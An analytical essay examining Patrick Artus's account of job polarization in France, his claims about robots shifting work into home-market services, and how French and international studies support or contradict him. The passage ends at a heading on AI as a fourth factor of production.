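# Patrick Artus on job polarization, technology and AI

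## What job polarization is and how Artus describes it

Job polarization occurs when the share of middle-skill, middle-wage jobs falls while the shares at the top and bottom rise. Economists have documented it in the United States and Britain, and with more dispute in continental Europe. Most explanations give computers a large role. The French economist Patrick Artus, who calls it *bipolarisation*, has argued for more than a decade that middle-skill, middle-wage jobs are disappearing across rich countries and that new technology speeds this up.

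Artus began his career in 1975 at INSEE, the French statistics office, and later spent 20 years as head of research at the bank Natixis before becoming its chief economist, according to *Patrick Artus* (2025), a biography by Ipsos, the polling company where he is a director. Le Cercle des économistes' *Patrick Artus* also lists him as a professor at the Paris School of Economics. He now works with the asset manager Ossiam and signed Artus and Gravet's *L'intelligence artificielle, un quatrième facteur de production* (2026) as Ossiam's senior economic adviser.

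### The standard account

CEPREMAP (2021), a Paris research centre, describes polarization as a simultaneous rise in the share of low-skilled workers, fall in the share of intermediate jobs and rise in the share of high-wage jobs. Plotting the change in each job's share against its pay gives a U-shaped curve. Intermediate jobs can grow in number even as their share falls, if other jobs grow faster. Because shares add up to 100%, a fall in the middle always means a rise at one end or both, but polarization in the strict sense requires a rise at both.

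Real data often don't show a full U shape. BNP Paribas (2019) points out that the dip in the middle and the rise at the top are easy to find, while the rise at the bottom is often weak and sometimes absent. The curve is then closer to a J, which is more a sign of a workforce becoming better educated and more skilled than of one splitting in two.

The usual explanation of the U starts from tasks rather than whole jobs. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) start from the fact that computers follow explicit rules. A computer can therefore take over a task, mental or manual, if someone can write it down as a procedure, such as totalling a ledger or repeating the same weld. Economists call such tasks routine, even though some require skill. Bookkeeping, for example, takes training, and a good bookkeeper earned a decent wage. Computers substitute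 for workers in routine tasks, which lowers demand for labour, but they complement workers in non-routine problem-solving and complex communication. An engineer who can run calculations easily, for example, gets more done and is worth more to an employer.

The argument depends on routine and non-routine tasks being imperfect substitutes, a condition that Autor and colleagues spell out. A firm short of judgement then cannot make up for it by buying more calculation. If it could, cheap computing would displace the problem-solvers too.

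The theory predicts a loss of middle-wage jobs only if routine jobs pay middle wages. Dares' *Polarisation sur les marchés du travail* (2018), a research digest from the French labour ministry, summarises work on the United States by the economists Zsófia Bárány and Christian Siegel. Between 1950 and 2007, half of American routine employment was in industry, where routine work took up 80% of all hours, and routine jobs tended to pay wages around the middle of the scale. When machines took over routine tasks, middle-wage employment therefore shrank. This left non-routine mental work at the top of the scale, which computers make more productive, and non-routine manual work at the bottom, such as cleaning, serving and caring, which most people can learn quickly but which nobody had managed to reduce to a set of rules.

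Skill-biased technical change, the older hypothesis, holds that new technology favours more skilled workers over less skilled ones at every skill level, so the least skilled jobs should suffer most. Goos and Manning (2003) identified low-wage employment as the point on which the routine-task account makes a different prediction. In the published version of that study, *Lousy and lovely jobs*, Goos and Manning (2007) reported that employment shares in the United Kingdom had risen since 1975 in both the highest-wage and the lowest-wage occupations, which fits the routine-task account better. They also estimated that polarization could explain a third of the increase in the gap between the median wage and the 10th percentile, and half of the increase in the gap between the median and the 90th percentile.

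The standard reference for the United States is a 2013 article by David Autor and David Dorn on the growth of low-skill service jobs. According to Dares, high-wage jobs there expanded at the expense of middle-wage jobs in the 1980s and 1990s, and low-wage jobs did so in the 1990s and 2000s.

Machines and software had replaced people in many routine, mid-income jobs, but Alan Manning, in *Lovely and lousy jobs* (2013), saw no reason why the jobs affected should always be the middle-skill ones. The link between routine work and middle-skill jobs is specific to a period, and a technology able to do different tasks could affect jobs at a different skill level.

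### Jobs sorted by industry

Artus (2017), in *Schumpeter et les robots*, a note for the think tank GenerationLibre, cites all three studies as support for the view that robotization polarizes the labour market. By robotization he means replacing labour with robots and digital equipment, and in 2017 he counted AI as part of it. However, he describes polarization in terms of industries rather than tasks or occupations ranked by pay.

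Artus set this out in *Quelles conditions pour que le fonctionnement du marché du travail ne conduise*, a 2015 paper for the Cercle des économistes, an association of French economists to which he belongs. He asked what it would take for employees not to turn against the world of work. His first condition is that the economy create intermediate jobs again. He attributes their disappearance to changes in the relative size of industries. Manufacturing, which he equates with intermediate jobs, has shrunk, while business and financial services, which he equates with highly skilled jobs, have grown. Retail and what he calls "services domestiques", which he equates with low-skilled jobs, have also grown.

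The French phrase is better translated as "home-market services" than as "domestic services", which suggests maids and home helps. Artus means services sold inside the country, which no producer abroad can undercut. In 2017 he gave retail, transport and property services as examples, and contrasted them with exportable services, namely finance, law, accounting, engineering and tourism. The boundary had moved a little since 2015, when he listed retail next to home-market services and not among them. He also uses this division, which is based on foreign competition, to say something about skill, and the two do not always match. For example, an airline pilot works in transport, a home-market service, while a hotel porter works in tourism, an exportable one. Artus partly addresses this by referring to "unsophisticated" home-market services, but he does not say how much of the sector the adjective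 covers.

Most researchers who study polarization instead rank all occupations by their typical wage at the start of the period, divide the ranking into groups and track each group's share of employment. They classify workers by occupation, regardless of where they work.

In a car-parts factory, an accountant's wage is in the upper part of the scale and a cleaner's is near the bottom, but a classification by industry counts both jobs as intermediate because they are in manufacturing. If the factory dismisses two machine operators and hires another accountant and another cleaner, its workforce has polarized, but the count by industry doesn't change.

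An industry count can also err in the opposite direction, showing a loss of intermediate jobs when no one's work has changed. Suppose the factory keeps its machine operators but moves its accountant and its cleaner to outside firms, where they do the same work for the same pay. The count now shows two fewer intermediate jobs. The accountant counts as highly skilled. The cleaner counts as low-skilled if the statistician files contract cleaning under property services, and as highly skilled if it goes under business services. Artus knows that outsourcing happens on a large scale, because he names it as one of the ways robotization may lead to more service jobs, but he does not discuss how it affects his categories.

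This matters in practice to the extent that the change takes place inside industries, and the American figures in Dares suggest that much of it does. From 1960 to 2007, non-routine mental work gained 13 percentage points of total employment and routine work lost 19, and both shifts occurred in all sectors. Non-routine manual work gained 6 points, only half of which came from jobs moving between sectors. Fredrik Heyman's study of Sweden between 1997 and 2013, which Dares also covers, found that highly skilled jobs gained ground and middle-skill jobs lost it within individual firms. And if half of American routine employment was in industry, much of the rest was presumably in offices that Artus would place under services.

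Artus does not apply the scheme entirely consistently in his 2015 paper. He classes jobs in finance and consulting as highly skilled, then includes middle managers in both fields among the intermediate jobs that digital technology might remove next.

Counting by industry still has advantages. Employment figures by industry exist for almost every rich country and come out quickly, which suits Artus because he writes frequent short notes comparing many countries. The decline of manufacturing in France is also large enough to show up even if the figures are quite inaccurate. Artus reports that manufacturing fell from 14.4% of employment to 9.3% in 20 years. Some American evidence also supports his approach. Bárány and Siegel date the start of polarization in the United States to the 1950s, well before office computers, and trace it to the shift of employment from industry to services.

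The choice of method also affects which remedies seem appropriate. If intermediate jobs are factory jobs, the obvious way to get them back is to bring back factories, and reindustrialization is one of the two remedies Artus offers in 2015. The other is moving personal services upmarket, towards more sophisticated work. Someone who counted clerks and technicians across the whole economy as intermediate jobs would have less reason to start with manufacturing.

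### The two ends of the scale

Artus's description of job polarization changed between 2015 and 2017. In 2015 he described the textbook U shape, with both ends growing as business and financial services gained share alongside retail and home-market services. In 2017 he still saw the middle disappearing and home-market services adding many jobs, but he wrote that the share of top jobs "n'augmente plus" (no longer rises).

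The 2015 and 2017 versions can be reconciled. "No longer" implies that the top grew for a time, and the American record shows that the two ends can expand in different decades. But Artus does not say when or why the growth stopped, and he still uses the word *bipolarisation* for a labour market in which, by his own description, only one pole is growing.

Artus's account differs from those of other researchers. BNP Paribas describes a J-shaped pattern, with a rise at the top but not at the bottom, whereas Artus's 2017 pattern has a rise at the bottom but not at the top. For France, CEPREMAP treats the growth of high-wage jobs over the preceding 25 years as settled and the growth of low-skilled jobs as disputed. Artus is confident that low-skilled jobs grew, and he leaves out the growth of high-wage jobs. *The new labour inequalities*, from the Paris economic research institute OFCE, reports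 more even growth than either. It finds that the low-skilled and highly skilled groups in France each grew by about 4%, with one new job at each end for every two lost in the middle.

Whether the loss of middle jobs lowers the average wage depends on which shape is right. Suppose low, middle and high jobs pay 1, 2 and 3 and make up 30%, 40% and 30% of employment, so that the average wage is 2. If the middle loses ten percentage points and the two ends gain five each, the average is still 2, but wages are more unequal. If the bottom gains all ten, the average drops to 1.9. The second case is close to what Artus argued in 2017, when he said that the harm to worry about was a decline in the average quality of jobs, not unemployment. In the 2015 shape, the top grows as well, so the loss of intermediate jobs alone would not imply that decline.

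## How Artus thinks technology removes middle-skill jobs

In *Schumpeter et les robots*, Artus attributes the decline in average job quality to robots. In his account, robots raise productivity in the sectors that adopt them, which then need fewer workers. Households spend part of the extra income on services, and firms outsource service work that their own staff used to do. New jobs therefore appear mainly in services for the home market, where output per worker in France is 35% lower than in sectors that compete with foreign producers. The French report *For a Meaningful AI*, published by AI for Humanity, draws on Artus's paper in arguing that automation will further polarize the job market.

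The title refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as "creative destruction". Artus takes this to be the consensus view of growth and applies it at three levels. Inside a firm, new jobs are more productive than the ones they replace. Inside an industry, the firms that enter are more efficient than the firms that close. Across the economy, employment moves towards more modern and productive industries. He thinks robots fit this description inside firms and industries, but not across the economy.

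### Why France needs robots

Artus starts from trade rather than jobs. He complains that France sells mid-range products at high cost. To judge how sophisticated a country's products are, he uses the price elasticity of exports, which is roughly the percentage by which export volumes fall when prices rise by 1%. Buyers who can easily find the same thing elsewhere react strongly to price, so a high elasticity suggests unsophisticated products. By his estimates, a 10% price rise cuts France's export volume by about 7% and Germany's by about 4%. Yet at the end of 2016, unit labour costs in French manufacturing were only 5% below Germany's and 18% above those of Spain, whose products are about as sophisticated as France's. He blames both wages and taxes on business. Those taxes took 17.5% of French GDP in 2017, compared with an average of 11.5% in the rest of the euro area.

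A country in this position loses factories even without buying robots. French exports grew 18% less than world trade over 20 years, and Artus calculates that GDP and employment would be 5% higher if exports had kept pace. He therefore treats lost market share as a separate cause of the decline of French manufacturing, and robots as a remedy. Among the OECD countries he compares, those with more robots tend to have more sophisticated products, faster productivity growth in industry and larger external surpluses. France has few robots, and its robot density did not rise between 2010 and 2016.

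| Country | Robots per 100 manufacturing jobs, 1995 | Robots per 100 manufacturing jobs, 2016 (estimate) | Price elasticity of exports, 2002–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.37 | 2.53 | 0.39 |
| United States | 0.33 | 2.06 | 0.26 |
| Italy | 1.02 | 1.62 | 0.74 |
| Spain | 0.64 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| France | 0.70 | 1.22 | 0.69 |
| United Kingdom | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

In these figures from Artus, Britain had the fewest robots of the six countries but the exports least sensitive to price, so a country can evidently move upmarket without many robots, perhaps by selling services.

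France still has far fewer robots per manufacturing employee than Germany. Germany had 449 per 10,000 employees in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. France ranked in the world's top 20 but outside the top ten, so its figure was between China's 166 (22nd place) and Switzerland's 294 (tenth). That is between 37% and 65% of the German level, compared with 48% in Artus's figures for 2016.

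### What robots do to factory jobs

Artus estimates that if France had had as many robots per worker as Germany, productivity in French industry would have grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster over the previous 20 years. Industrial employment would then be 17% lower at the same output.

Artus's figure of 17% for job losses is slightly too high. An extra 0.8% a year raises output per worker by about 17% over 20 years. Producing the same output would then take about 15% fewer workers, since 1/1.17 is about 0.85. Artus seems to have mistaken the percentage gain in productivity for the percentage loss of jobs.

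The size of the effect is harder to believe. French factories had 1.22 robots for every 100 workers. At German robot density, the same output would require about 85 workers and 2.16 robots, so slightly less than one extra robot would replace about 15 people. That is a lot for one robot, even if it runs day and night, and Artus does not explain how he made the estimate. The estimate probably also captures the effects of modern equipment in general and of other differences between French and German factories. French firms spent only 0.5% of GDP on computers, telecoms equipment and robots combined in 2016, against 1.2% in the rest of the euro area. If the estimate does include these other effects, robots alone would bring France a smaller gain than he suggests and eliminate fewer jobs.

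The condition "at the same output" also matters, because Artus wants France to use robots so that it can sell more. If output also rose by 17%, industrial employment would not fall. He does not estimate how much market share robots would win back, so his figures don't show whether a more robotized French industry would employ more or fewer people.

### Where the new jobs appear

Artus finds no significant correlation across OECD countries between robots and unemployment, and infers that jobs lost in one sector reappear in another. He suggests that they reappear in services because of extra income and outsourcing.

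Artus mentions the income effect in a single phrase and doesn't spell out the steps. When a factory cuts its costs, its customers pay less, its owners earn more or its remaining staff get a raise, so someone has more to spend. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, explains why this spending doesn't bring back all the factory jobs. Lower prices raise demand for industrial goods, but this makes up for only part of the lost work because people substitute these goods for other purchases to a limited extent. A household that saves money on a washing machine rarely buys a second one, but it may eat out more often, and the restaurant has to hire its waiters locally.

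French employment has moved in the direction Artus describes. Frocrain and Giraud (2018), in *The Evolution of Tradable and Non‑Tradable Employment*, class an industry as exposed if its jobs are much more geographically concentrated than its customers, and as sheltered otherwise. Bakeries are sheltered, for example, because they are found wherever people live, while car plants are exposed. Between 1999 and 2015, the exposed share of French employment fell from 27.5% to 23.6%. Exposed industries lost about 400,000 jobs and sheltered ones gained 2.78 million.

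The largest job gains in the sheltered sector were in health (364,000), construction (347,000) and residential care (277,000), not in the retail, transport and property services that Artus names. Health and care depend partly on public money, so their growth is weak evidence of how households spend the income that robots generate. In the exposed sector, manufacturing fell from 3.43 million jobs to 2.65 million, but services such as consultancy and programming, which pay better than factories on average, added 610,000.

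Frocrain and Giraud also provide some evidence for the income effect, in which people who work in exposed industries support local services with their spending. They estimate that every 100 exposed jobs created in a local labour market between 2008 and 2016 led to 80 more sheltered jobs there. To isolate the causal effect, they used the part of each area's job growth that national trends in its industries would predict.

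The same result is a problem for Artus's argument, because it presumably also works in reverse. Areas where sheltered employment fell sharply had often lost many exposed jobs. Unlike a factory that closes, one that automates and keeps up its output still generates income. But if that income goes to shareholders, they may spend it in another city or country. Ten large metropolitan areas accounted for almost 60% of the growth in sheltered jobs. Artus's argument can therefore be right for France as a whole but wrong for the town where the factory is.

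Outsourcing accounted for a large share of France's industrial job losses, but mostly before Artus wrote. Lilas Demmou, an economist then at the Treasury, attributed 25% of the industrial jobs lost between 1980 and 2007 to outsourcing and 30% to productivity gains. Her estimate for foreign competition ranged from 13% to 40%, depending on the method. From 2000 to 2007, however, outsourcing explained only about 5% of the losses, while productivity gains explained about two-thirds. Those gains come from every kind of improvement in production, so the share due to robots must be smaller.

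### Better factories and a lower average

Artus concludes that robotization is Schumpeterian in the exposed sectors and "anti-Schumpeterian" in the economy as a whole. He considers this unprecedented, because technical progress normally moves a whole economy upmarket.

An example with invented employment shares shows how a shift of workers into sheltered sectors lowers average productivity. Suppose output per worker is 100 in the exposed sectors and, following Artus's 35% gap, 65 in the sheltered ones. If 30% of workers are in exposed sectors and 70% in sheltered ones, average output per worker is 75.5. If the split moves to 25% and 75%, the average falls to 73.75, although no job has become less productive. Productivity in the exposed sectors must then rise by 7%, to 107, to bring the average back to 75.5.

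If robots caused the move, they would easily meet that condition. Suppose they let 25 workers produce what 30 produced before. Productivity in the exposed sector then rises by 20%, to 120, and the average rises to 78.75. The average must rise whenever the factories keep up their output and the displaced workers find jobs, because the country gets the same goods as before plus whatever those workers now produce. Average productivity can fall only if the exposed sector's output shrinks, and lost market share explains that better than robots do.

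Outsourcing can distort sector productivity figures as well as job counts. Suppose five of the 30 exposed workers are cleaners and guards who each produce 65, and their employer transfers them to a contractor in the sheltered sector. The exposed sector's average rises from 100 to 107, which looks like a 7% productivity gain, but the average across both sectors is still 75.5.

The shift between sectors is also modest. Applying Artus's 35% gap to the shares Frocrain and Giraud report gives a loss of about 1.8% in average productivity over 16 years, before counting any gains within the sectors. This estimate is rough because they don't divide exposed from sheltered industries exactly as he does.

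The evidence is mixed on the claim that the new jobs are worse. Frocrain and Giraud find that sheltered employees earned an average of €34,103 before tax in 2015, 21% less than the €43,258 in exposed industries. But their education levels were similar, with 38% of sheltered workers and 41% of exposed workers holding a college diploma. Pay also differs less than productivity between the two groups, and the productivity gap widened much faster than the pay gap between 2010 and 2015. One explanation is that sheltered employers have to compete with exposed ones for workers. A hairdresser who serves no more customers than ten years ago still needs a raise to stay in the trade, and the salon charges more to pay for it. So a displaced factory worker may well take a pay cut, but low productivity in a sector doesn't show that its jobs need little skill.

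### The harm he expects

In 2015 Artus said that losing intermediate jobs directly widens income inequality and frustrates young people, who study for longer and then cannot find work that matches their education. He also blamed inequality on very flexible forms of employment, which weaken employees' bargaining power. He feared that France, Germany and Italy would follow the United States, where the real median wage was stagnating and the poorest were losing income. He thought employees with low or middling skills would soon find this unbearable and reject the way the labour market works. This is a political risk, but he discussed it as a problem of work and management rather than elections.

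In the 2017 note, Artus argues that having too few robots threatens France's public finances. Unless France moves upmarket, he says, wages in the exposed sectors will have to fall, and the state will have to make welfare less generous so that it can cut business taxes.

### His remedies

This is one reason why Artus opposes a tax on robots. He accepts that there is some logic in taxing the income from robots if they replace workers, because the payroll taxes that fund social protection would shrink. But he argues that robots change the kinds of jobs people do, not the number of jobs, and that France needs more robots to be competitive. He calls the claim about jobs a hypothesis, and concedes that economists lack hindsight and that several studies find an overall loss of employment. If those studies are right, competitiveness is his only remaining argument against the tax.

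He would instead let firms write off technological investment against tax very quickly, which makes it cheaper to buy equipment early. He also wants easier entry into protected markets and a more flexible labour market. The comparison with Germany gives little support to the labour market proposal, because on the OECD index he cites, Germany protected permanent staff as strictly as France did, and it had twice as many robots per worker.

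Training may be the bigger constraint. France scored 258 in the OECD's survey of adult skills, against 275 for Germany and 293 for Japan, and Artus doubts that the country has enough people able to use the new equipment. He thinks cutting payroll charges for skilled workers would not help, because they already have full employment and the cut would only push up their wages.

In 2015 Artus wrote that it would be better for the economy to create jobs that keep the distribution of income stable than for the state to redistribute income afterwards. He hoped reindustrialization would supply some of those jobs, but his 2017 estimates weaken that hope, since a robotized factory needs fewer people for the same output.

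Artus's remaining remedy, more sophisticated home-market services, is the one he aims most directly at job quality. He suggests e-commerce, advanced logistics, transport platforms, and health and paramedical services for older people. France had room to grow in e-commerce, which made up 6% of its retail sales in 2016 against 15.7% in Britain. But by his own argument, technology removes jobs in the sectors that adopt it. If warehouses replace shops and software replaces dispatchers, retail and transport can no longer absorb the workers whom factories let go, and he does not say where those workers would go instead. Care for older people largely avoids this problem, because moving upmarket there can mean training staff better rather than employing fewer. Families or the welfare budget, which Artus already considers hard to sustain, would still have to pay the higher wages of these workers.

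## Whether the data support his account

Artus makes one claim about which jobs France has gained and lost, and another about the role of robots. French economists disagree about the first mainly because they disagree about what happened to the lowest-paid jobs.

### Has French employment polarized?

Reshef and Toubal (2019), in *La polarisation de l'emploi en France*, find that employment in France has polarized. They used the staff declarations that French employers must file each year, and covered the private sector, except farming, from 1994 to 2013. They left out the public sector because they think forces other than trade and technology determine employment there. They counted paid hours rather than people, so a part-time job weighs less than a full-time one. They sorted the hours into seven groups and ranked the groups by hourly pay in 1994.

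| Group, from lowest to highest paid | Pay in 1994 (median = 1) | Share of hours in 1994 (%) | Change 1994–2013 (points) | Change per year 1994–2007 | Change per year 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service workers | 0.66 | 11.19 | +3.95 | +0.23 | +0.15 |
| Unskilled manual workers | 0.70 | 13.81 | −4.14 | −0.20 | −0.24 |
| Skilled manual workers | 0.82 | 26.63 | −3.32 | −0.05 | −0.52 |
| Office workers | 1.00 | 24.46 | −4.05 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
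| Mid-level professionals | 1.15 | 4.81 | −0.36 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Engineers and technicians | 1.59 | 9.16 | +5.18 | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Managers, owners and senior professionals | 1.96 | 9.95 | +2.74 | +0.03 | +0.46 |

The lowest-paid group and the two best-paid groups gained share, and the groups in between lost it. Reshef and Toubal see a clear U shape in this, and say the change was faster in France than in the United States or Britain. One reason they give is that French wages are relatively rigid, so employment adjusts instead.

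The unskilled manual workers don't fit the U shape well. In 1994 they earned only slightly more than service workers, and their share of hours then fell by more than the service workers' share rose. Together the two groups worked 25.0% of hours in 1994 and 24.8% in 2013. Low-paid work therefore did not grow as a share of total hours, but moved from factories to shops, restaurants and private homes.

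The same figures count against Artus's claim that the average quality of jobs is falling, at least if pay measures quality. At 1994 pay rates, the changes in the table would have raised average hourly pay by about 6%, because the share of top jobs grew so much. The figures also contradict his 2017 statement that this share no longer rises. The combined share of the two best-paid groups rose by 0.27 percentage points a year before the 2008 crisis and by 0.82 points a year after it. Reshef and Toubal attribute part of the later gain to service workers losing their jobs in the crisis, which raised everyone else's share.

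The data support Artus more strongly on inequality. Reshef and Toubal found that the spread of pay across the seven groups grew by 6.6%. It would have grown by 12.1% if pay had stayed at its 1994 level and only the mix of jobs had changed, and shrunk by 2.4% if only pay had changed. The calculation includes both the growth of well-paid jobs and the loss of middle-paid ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss that worries Artus.

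### The case against

In December 2020, France Stratégie, the French government's policy institute, reached a different conclusion in *Labour market polarisation*. The paper examined official occupational categories, individual wages and the average pay of each occupation. On all three measures, the middle shrank in favour of managers and professionals, and the share of low-skilled jobs did not rise.

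In *Mise en activité à partir de la note de France Stratégie*, two French teachers, Breul and Jellouli, reproduced the note's charts and methods for use in schools. One measure ranked occupations by their average income in 2005 and treated the lowest-paid 20% as low-skilled. Between 1996 and 2017, this group's share of employment rose by only 0.1 points, while the next group's fell by about 6 points and the top group's rose by about 4.

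That 0.1-point gain is very close to the 0.2-point loss for the two lowest-paid groups in Reshef and Toubal's table. The two sides therefore disagree more about which workers belong in the bottom group than about the numbers. The group grew if it includes only service workers, but barely changed if it also includes unskilled factory workers.

The result also depends on which workers are counted. France Stratégie included farmers, and in the ranking that Breul and Jellouli reproduce, people with small and medium-sized farms earn almost as little as personal-service workers. Farmers' share of French employment fell by 5.7 percentage points between 1982 and 2020, according to INSEE. Including them therefore offsets some of the growth in low-paid service jobs, even though the decline in farming has little to do with robots or computers.

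The wage measure is weak for a different reason. It reflects pay more than kinds of jobs. The share of employees in the lowest-paid tenth fell by 0.8 points even after France Stratégie raised the thresholds in line with the median wage. But the French minimum wage rose faster than the median for much of this time, so a cleaner can move out of the low-wage group without any change in the work.

International comparisons tend to make France look more polarized because they define low-skilled work more broadly. The OECD counts all sales and personal-service workers as low-skilled. On that definition, as Breul and Jellouli read the chart, the low-skilled share of jobs rose by about 4 points between 1995 and 2015, the highly skilled share rose by about 8 and the middle-skilled share fell by about 12.

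Reshef and Toubal (2021), in *Polarisation du marché du travail*, replied that surveys of the kind France Stratégie used tend to miss low-paid people. Undocumented immigrants may not be on the lists statisticians sample from, and people who work odd hours are harder to interview. Employers' declarations cover almost everyone outside the informal economy. This is a good reason to think that surveys understate the number of low-paid workers, but the undercount would hide growth in that number only if it had worsened over time.

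Their second piece of evidence suggests that the data source isn't the main problem. The economist Sébastien Bock took the same labour force survey, applied the method Autor and Dorn had used for the United States, and found a U shape between 1994 and 2008. If the same survey can produce either result, the method and the period must matter a great deal.

The period matters because the share of low-skilled work in France rose only from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. This finding comes from *La polarisation des emplois* (2015), an earlier France Stratégie paper by Jolly, who also co-wrote the 2020 note. Bock's chart mostly covers those years. Jolly reports that low-paid occupations declined between the early 1980s and 2010–2012, as did middling ones, with home helps and childminders as the big exceptions among the low-paid.

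Reshef and Toubal also argue that a J shape, with a stable bottom, is still polarization. If low-paid jobs stay at a quarter of employment while the middle shrinks, society ends up with two groups and few people between them. This social concern is reasonable and close to Artus's own, but counting a J shape as polarization requires a broader definition than the one they start from. Their argument also does not support his claim that home-market services are adding low-skilled jobs faster than other low-skilled jobs disappear.

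### Europe and the latest figures

Artus describes polarization as common to the rich countries. Jolly found that the pattern fits the United States much better than Europe. In the United States, the lowest-paid occupations have gained share of employment since the 1990s. Between 1993 and 2006, the bottom and middle thirds of the pay scale lost share in Italy and, less strongly, in France, Austria, Denmark and Luxembourg. Both ends grew in seven other countries, including Germany, Spain and Sweden, but the bottom grew about as much as the top only in Britain and the Netherlands.

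Jolly's American figures also show that growth at the top stopped for a time before the 2008 crisis. Artus's 2017 description, in which the bottom grows and the top no longer gains, resembles the United States in those years more than it resembles France.

The Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi, a French advisory body on employment, also thought that jobs were shifting mainly towards the top. *For a Meaningful AI*, the 2018 report led by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani, cites this view as well as Artus's.

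More recent figures favour the advisory body's view. Cadet, Robert and Vero (2025) report in *Les emplois peu qualifiés sont toujours là*, a paper from the public research centre Céreq, that low-skilled jobs made up 17.1% of French employment in 2023. They call this share relatively stable and say it contradicts the idea of an increasingly polarized labour market. According to INSEE, managers and professionals made up 23.8% of people in work in 2025, up 0.9 points in a year, while the share of manual workers fell by 0.4 points to 17.5%.

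Cadet and colleagues do find the shift from industry to services that Artus describes. They compared the jobs of people who left education in 1998 and in 2017, three years after each group left. Low-skilled manual work fell from 14% to 8% of these jobs, while low-skilled clerical and service work rose from 9% to 12%. So for many people starting work, a low-skilled service job has replaced a low-skilled factory job rather than an intermediate job.

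Artus misses this because he treats manufacturing jobs as intermediate. In Reshef and Toubal's data, the share of private-sector hours worked by unskilled industrial workers fell by 5.0 percentage points, and the share worked by skilled industrial workers fell by 3.9. More than half of the decline in factory work was therefore in jobs that paid about 29% less than the median.

In their data, shifts in employment between 88 industries also explain only 22% of the change in the mix of jobs. The rest took place inside industries, where an industry count can't capture it. Office workers, whom Artus would mostly place under services, lost more ground than skilled manual workers did.

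### Do robots cause the shift?

Even if the French job market had polarized as Artus describes, robots might not be the reason. His evidence is that he reports no significant correlation between robots and unemployment across OECD countries at any skill level. The 2017 note charts robots against productivity, export sophistication and external balances, but not against unemployment, so readers can't see which countries produce the result or how uncertain it is.

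In a note for Natixis, Artus contradicts this by linking heavy use of robots to high unemployment among low-skilled workers. The two findings cannot both be right for the same countries and years, and because the note is undated, it is unclear which one replaced the other. His argument assumes that people who lose factory jobs find work in services, but if robots leave low-skilled people unemployed, many of them never make that move.

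Neither correlation could settle the matter. Countries with many robots differ from countries with few in their training systems, wage bargaining, exports and many other things that affect unemployment. Germany has many robots and low unemployment, but it also has a strong apprenticeship system and large export industries. Low unemployment may also lead to more robots, because firms that struggle to find workers have more reason to buy them. Any jobs the robots destroy would then be hard to see. With a few dozen countries at most, even a large effect might not be statistically significant.

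Unemployment is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because it leaves out people who stop looking for work and does not show whether a former machine operator now drives a van or designs machines. Artus infers the change in job types from the growth of service employment, some of which would probably have occurred without robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), tried to isolate the effect of robots on jobs and wages by comparing 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and from how quickly the same industries in Europe had adopted robots. An area full of car plants, for example, counts as highly exposed because carmakers in many countries bought robots. Using European adoption reduces the risk of mistaking a local slump or boom for an effect of robots. They estimated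 that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

The estimated net loss is roughly three jobs per robot across the whole economy, allowing for gains in other areas from cheaper goods. Artus's own figures for France imply a loss of about 15 factory jobs per robot, but he holds output constant and counts only industry. The lower estimate is still a net loss, which is what his argument requires.

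Artus correctly lists Acemoglu and Restrepo among the studies that find an overall loss of jobs, but he is wrong to include Graetz and Michaels, whose results support his own view on the number of jobs. Their *Robots at Work* (2018) covers industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. It estimates that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and finds no significant reduction in total employment. The 2015 working paper that Artus cites also found no significant effect on total hours.

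The data support Artus less on the kinds of jobs that robots affect. Graetz and Michaels found that robots reduced the share of work done by low-skilled people, whereas in his account robots increase low-skilled employment.

Other items on his list are also doubtful. The World Bank entry in his bibliography has a title about offshoring, not robots. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimate how many jobs machines could take over, not whether machines have reduced employment. Artus's concession that economists lacked hindsight was fair in 2017, but there was less evidence against him than his list suggests.

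Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, in *Competing with Robots* (2020), identified 598 French manufacturers, out of about 55,000, that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. These firms took on more staff overall, though production workers became a smaller part of their workforce. Their competitors lost business and cut jobs, and the net effect on employment in the industry was negative. This fits Artus's view that robots help firms to compete but reduce employment in the sectors that adopt them. The study does not follow the displaced workers into other sectors, so it does not show whether new service jobs make up for the loss.

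Reshef and Toubal's figures point to the same process on a larger scale. About 81% of the change in the mix of jobs came from some firms growing while others shrank, and only 19% from firms changing their own mix. They also report that their research with James Harrigan found that technology had a positive net effect on French employment between 1994 and 2007. The three measured technology by the engineers and technicians a firm employs, so their finding covers far more than robots.

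If robots did not create the low-skilled service jobs, cheaper labour may have. The French state has cut employers' social contributions on low-paid jobs since the early 1990s and gives households tax relief for hiring help at home. Using labour force surveys from 1982 to 2018, Goux and Maurin (2019) found in *Forty Years of Change in Labour Supply and Demand by Skill Level* that unskilled service and sales jobs grew only in occupations where employers received large reductions in contributions, and only while those reductions applied.

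Between 1990 and 2018, these unskilled workers' pay gap with managers and professionals narrowed by more than 20%, which would normally make unskilled workers less attractive to hire. But after contributions, the gap in their cost to employers barely changed, and after tax credits it widened slightly. Goux and Maurin conclude that, apart from these subsidized jobs, technology has almost always favoured more skilled work, including that of technicians and supervisors, some of whom belong to the middle group that Artus expects technology to empty.

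Robots could still release workers from factories while subsidies help create the service jobs those workers move into. But robots alone would not explain why the growth appeared only in subsidized occupations. Similarly, INSEE found that, excluding people employed directly by households, the job groups that were best paid in 1988 had grown at the expense of both middle-paid and low-paid ones.

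## What Artus expects AI to do to middle-skill and highly skilled jobs

Industrial robots mostly changed factory work. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, also affects office work, including well-paid jobs. Artus's record on this is thin and consists mainly of a warning from 2015, a definition from 2017 and a few paragraphs from September 2026. He does not explain in detail in any of these what AI will do to highly skilled work, but he publishes so many short notes that he may have done so elsewhere.

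### From a kind of robot to a fourth factor of production

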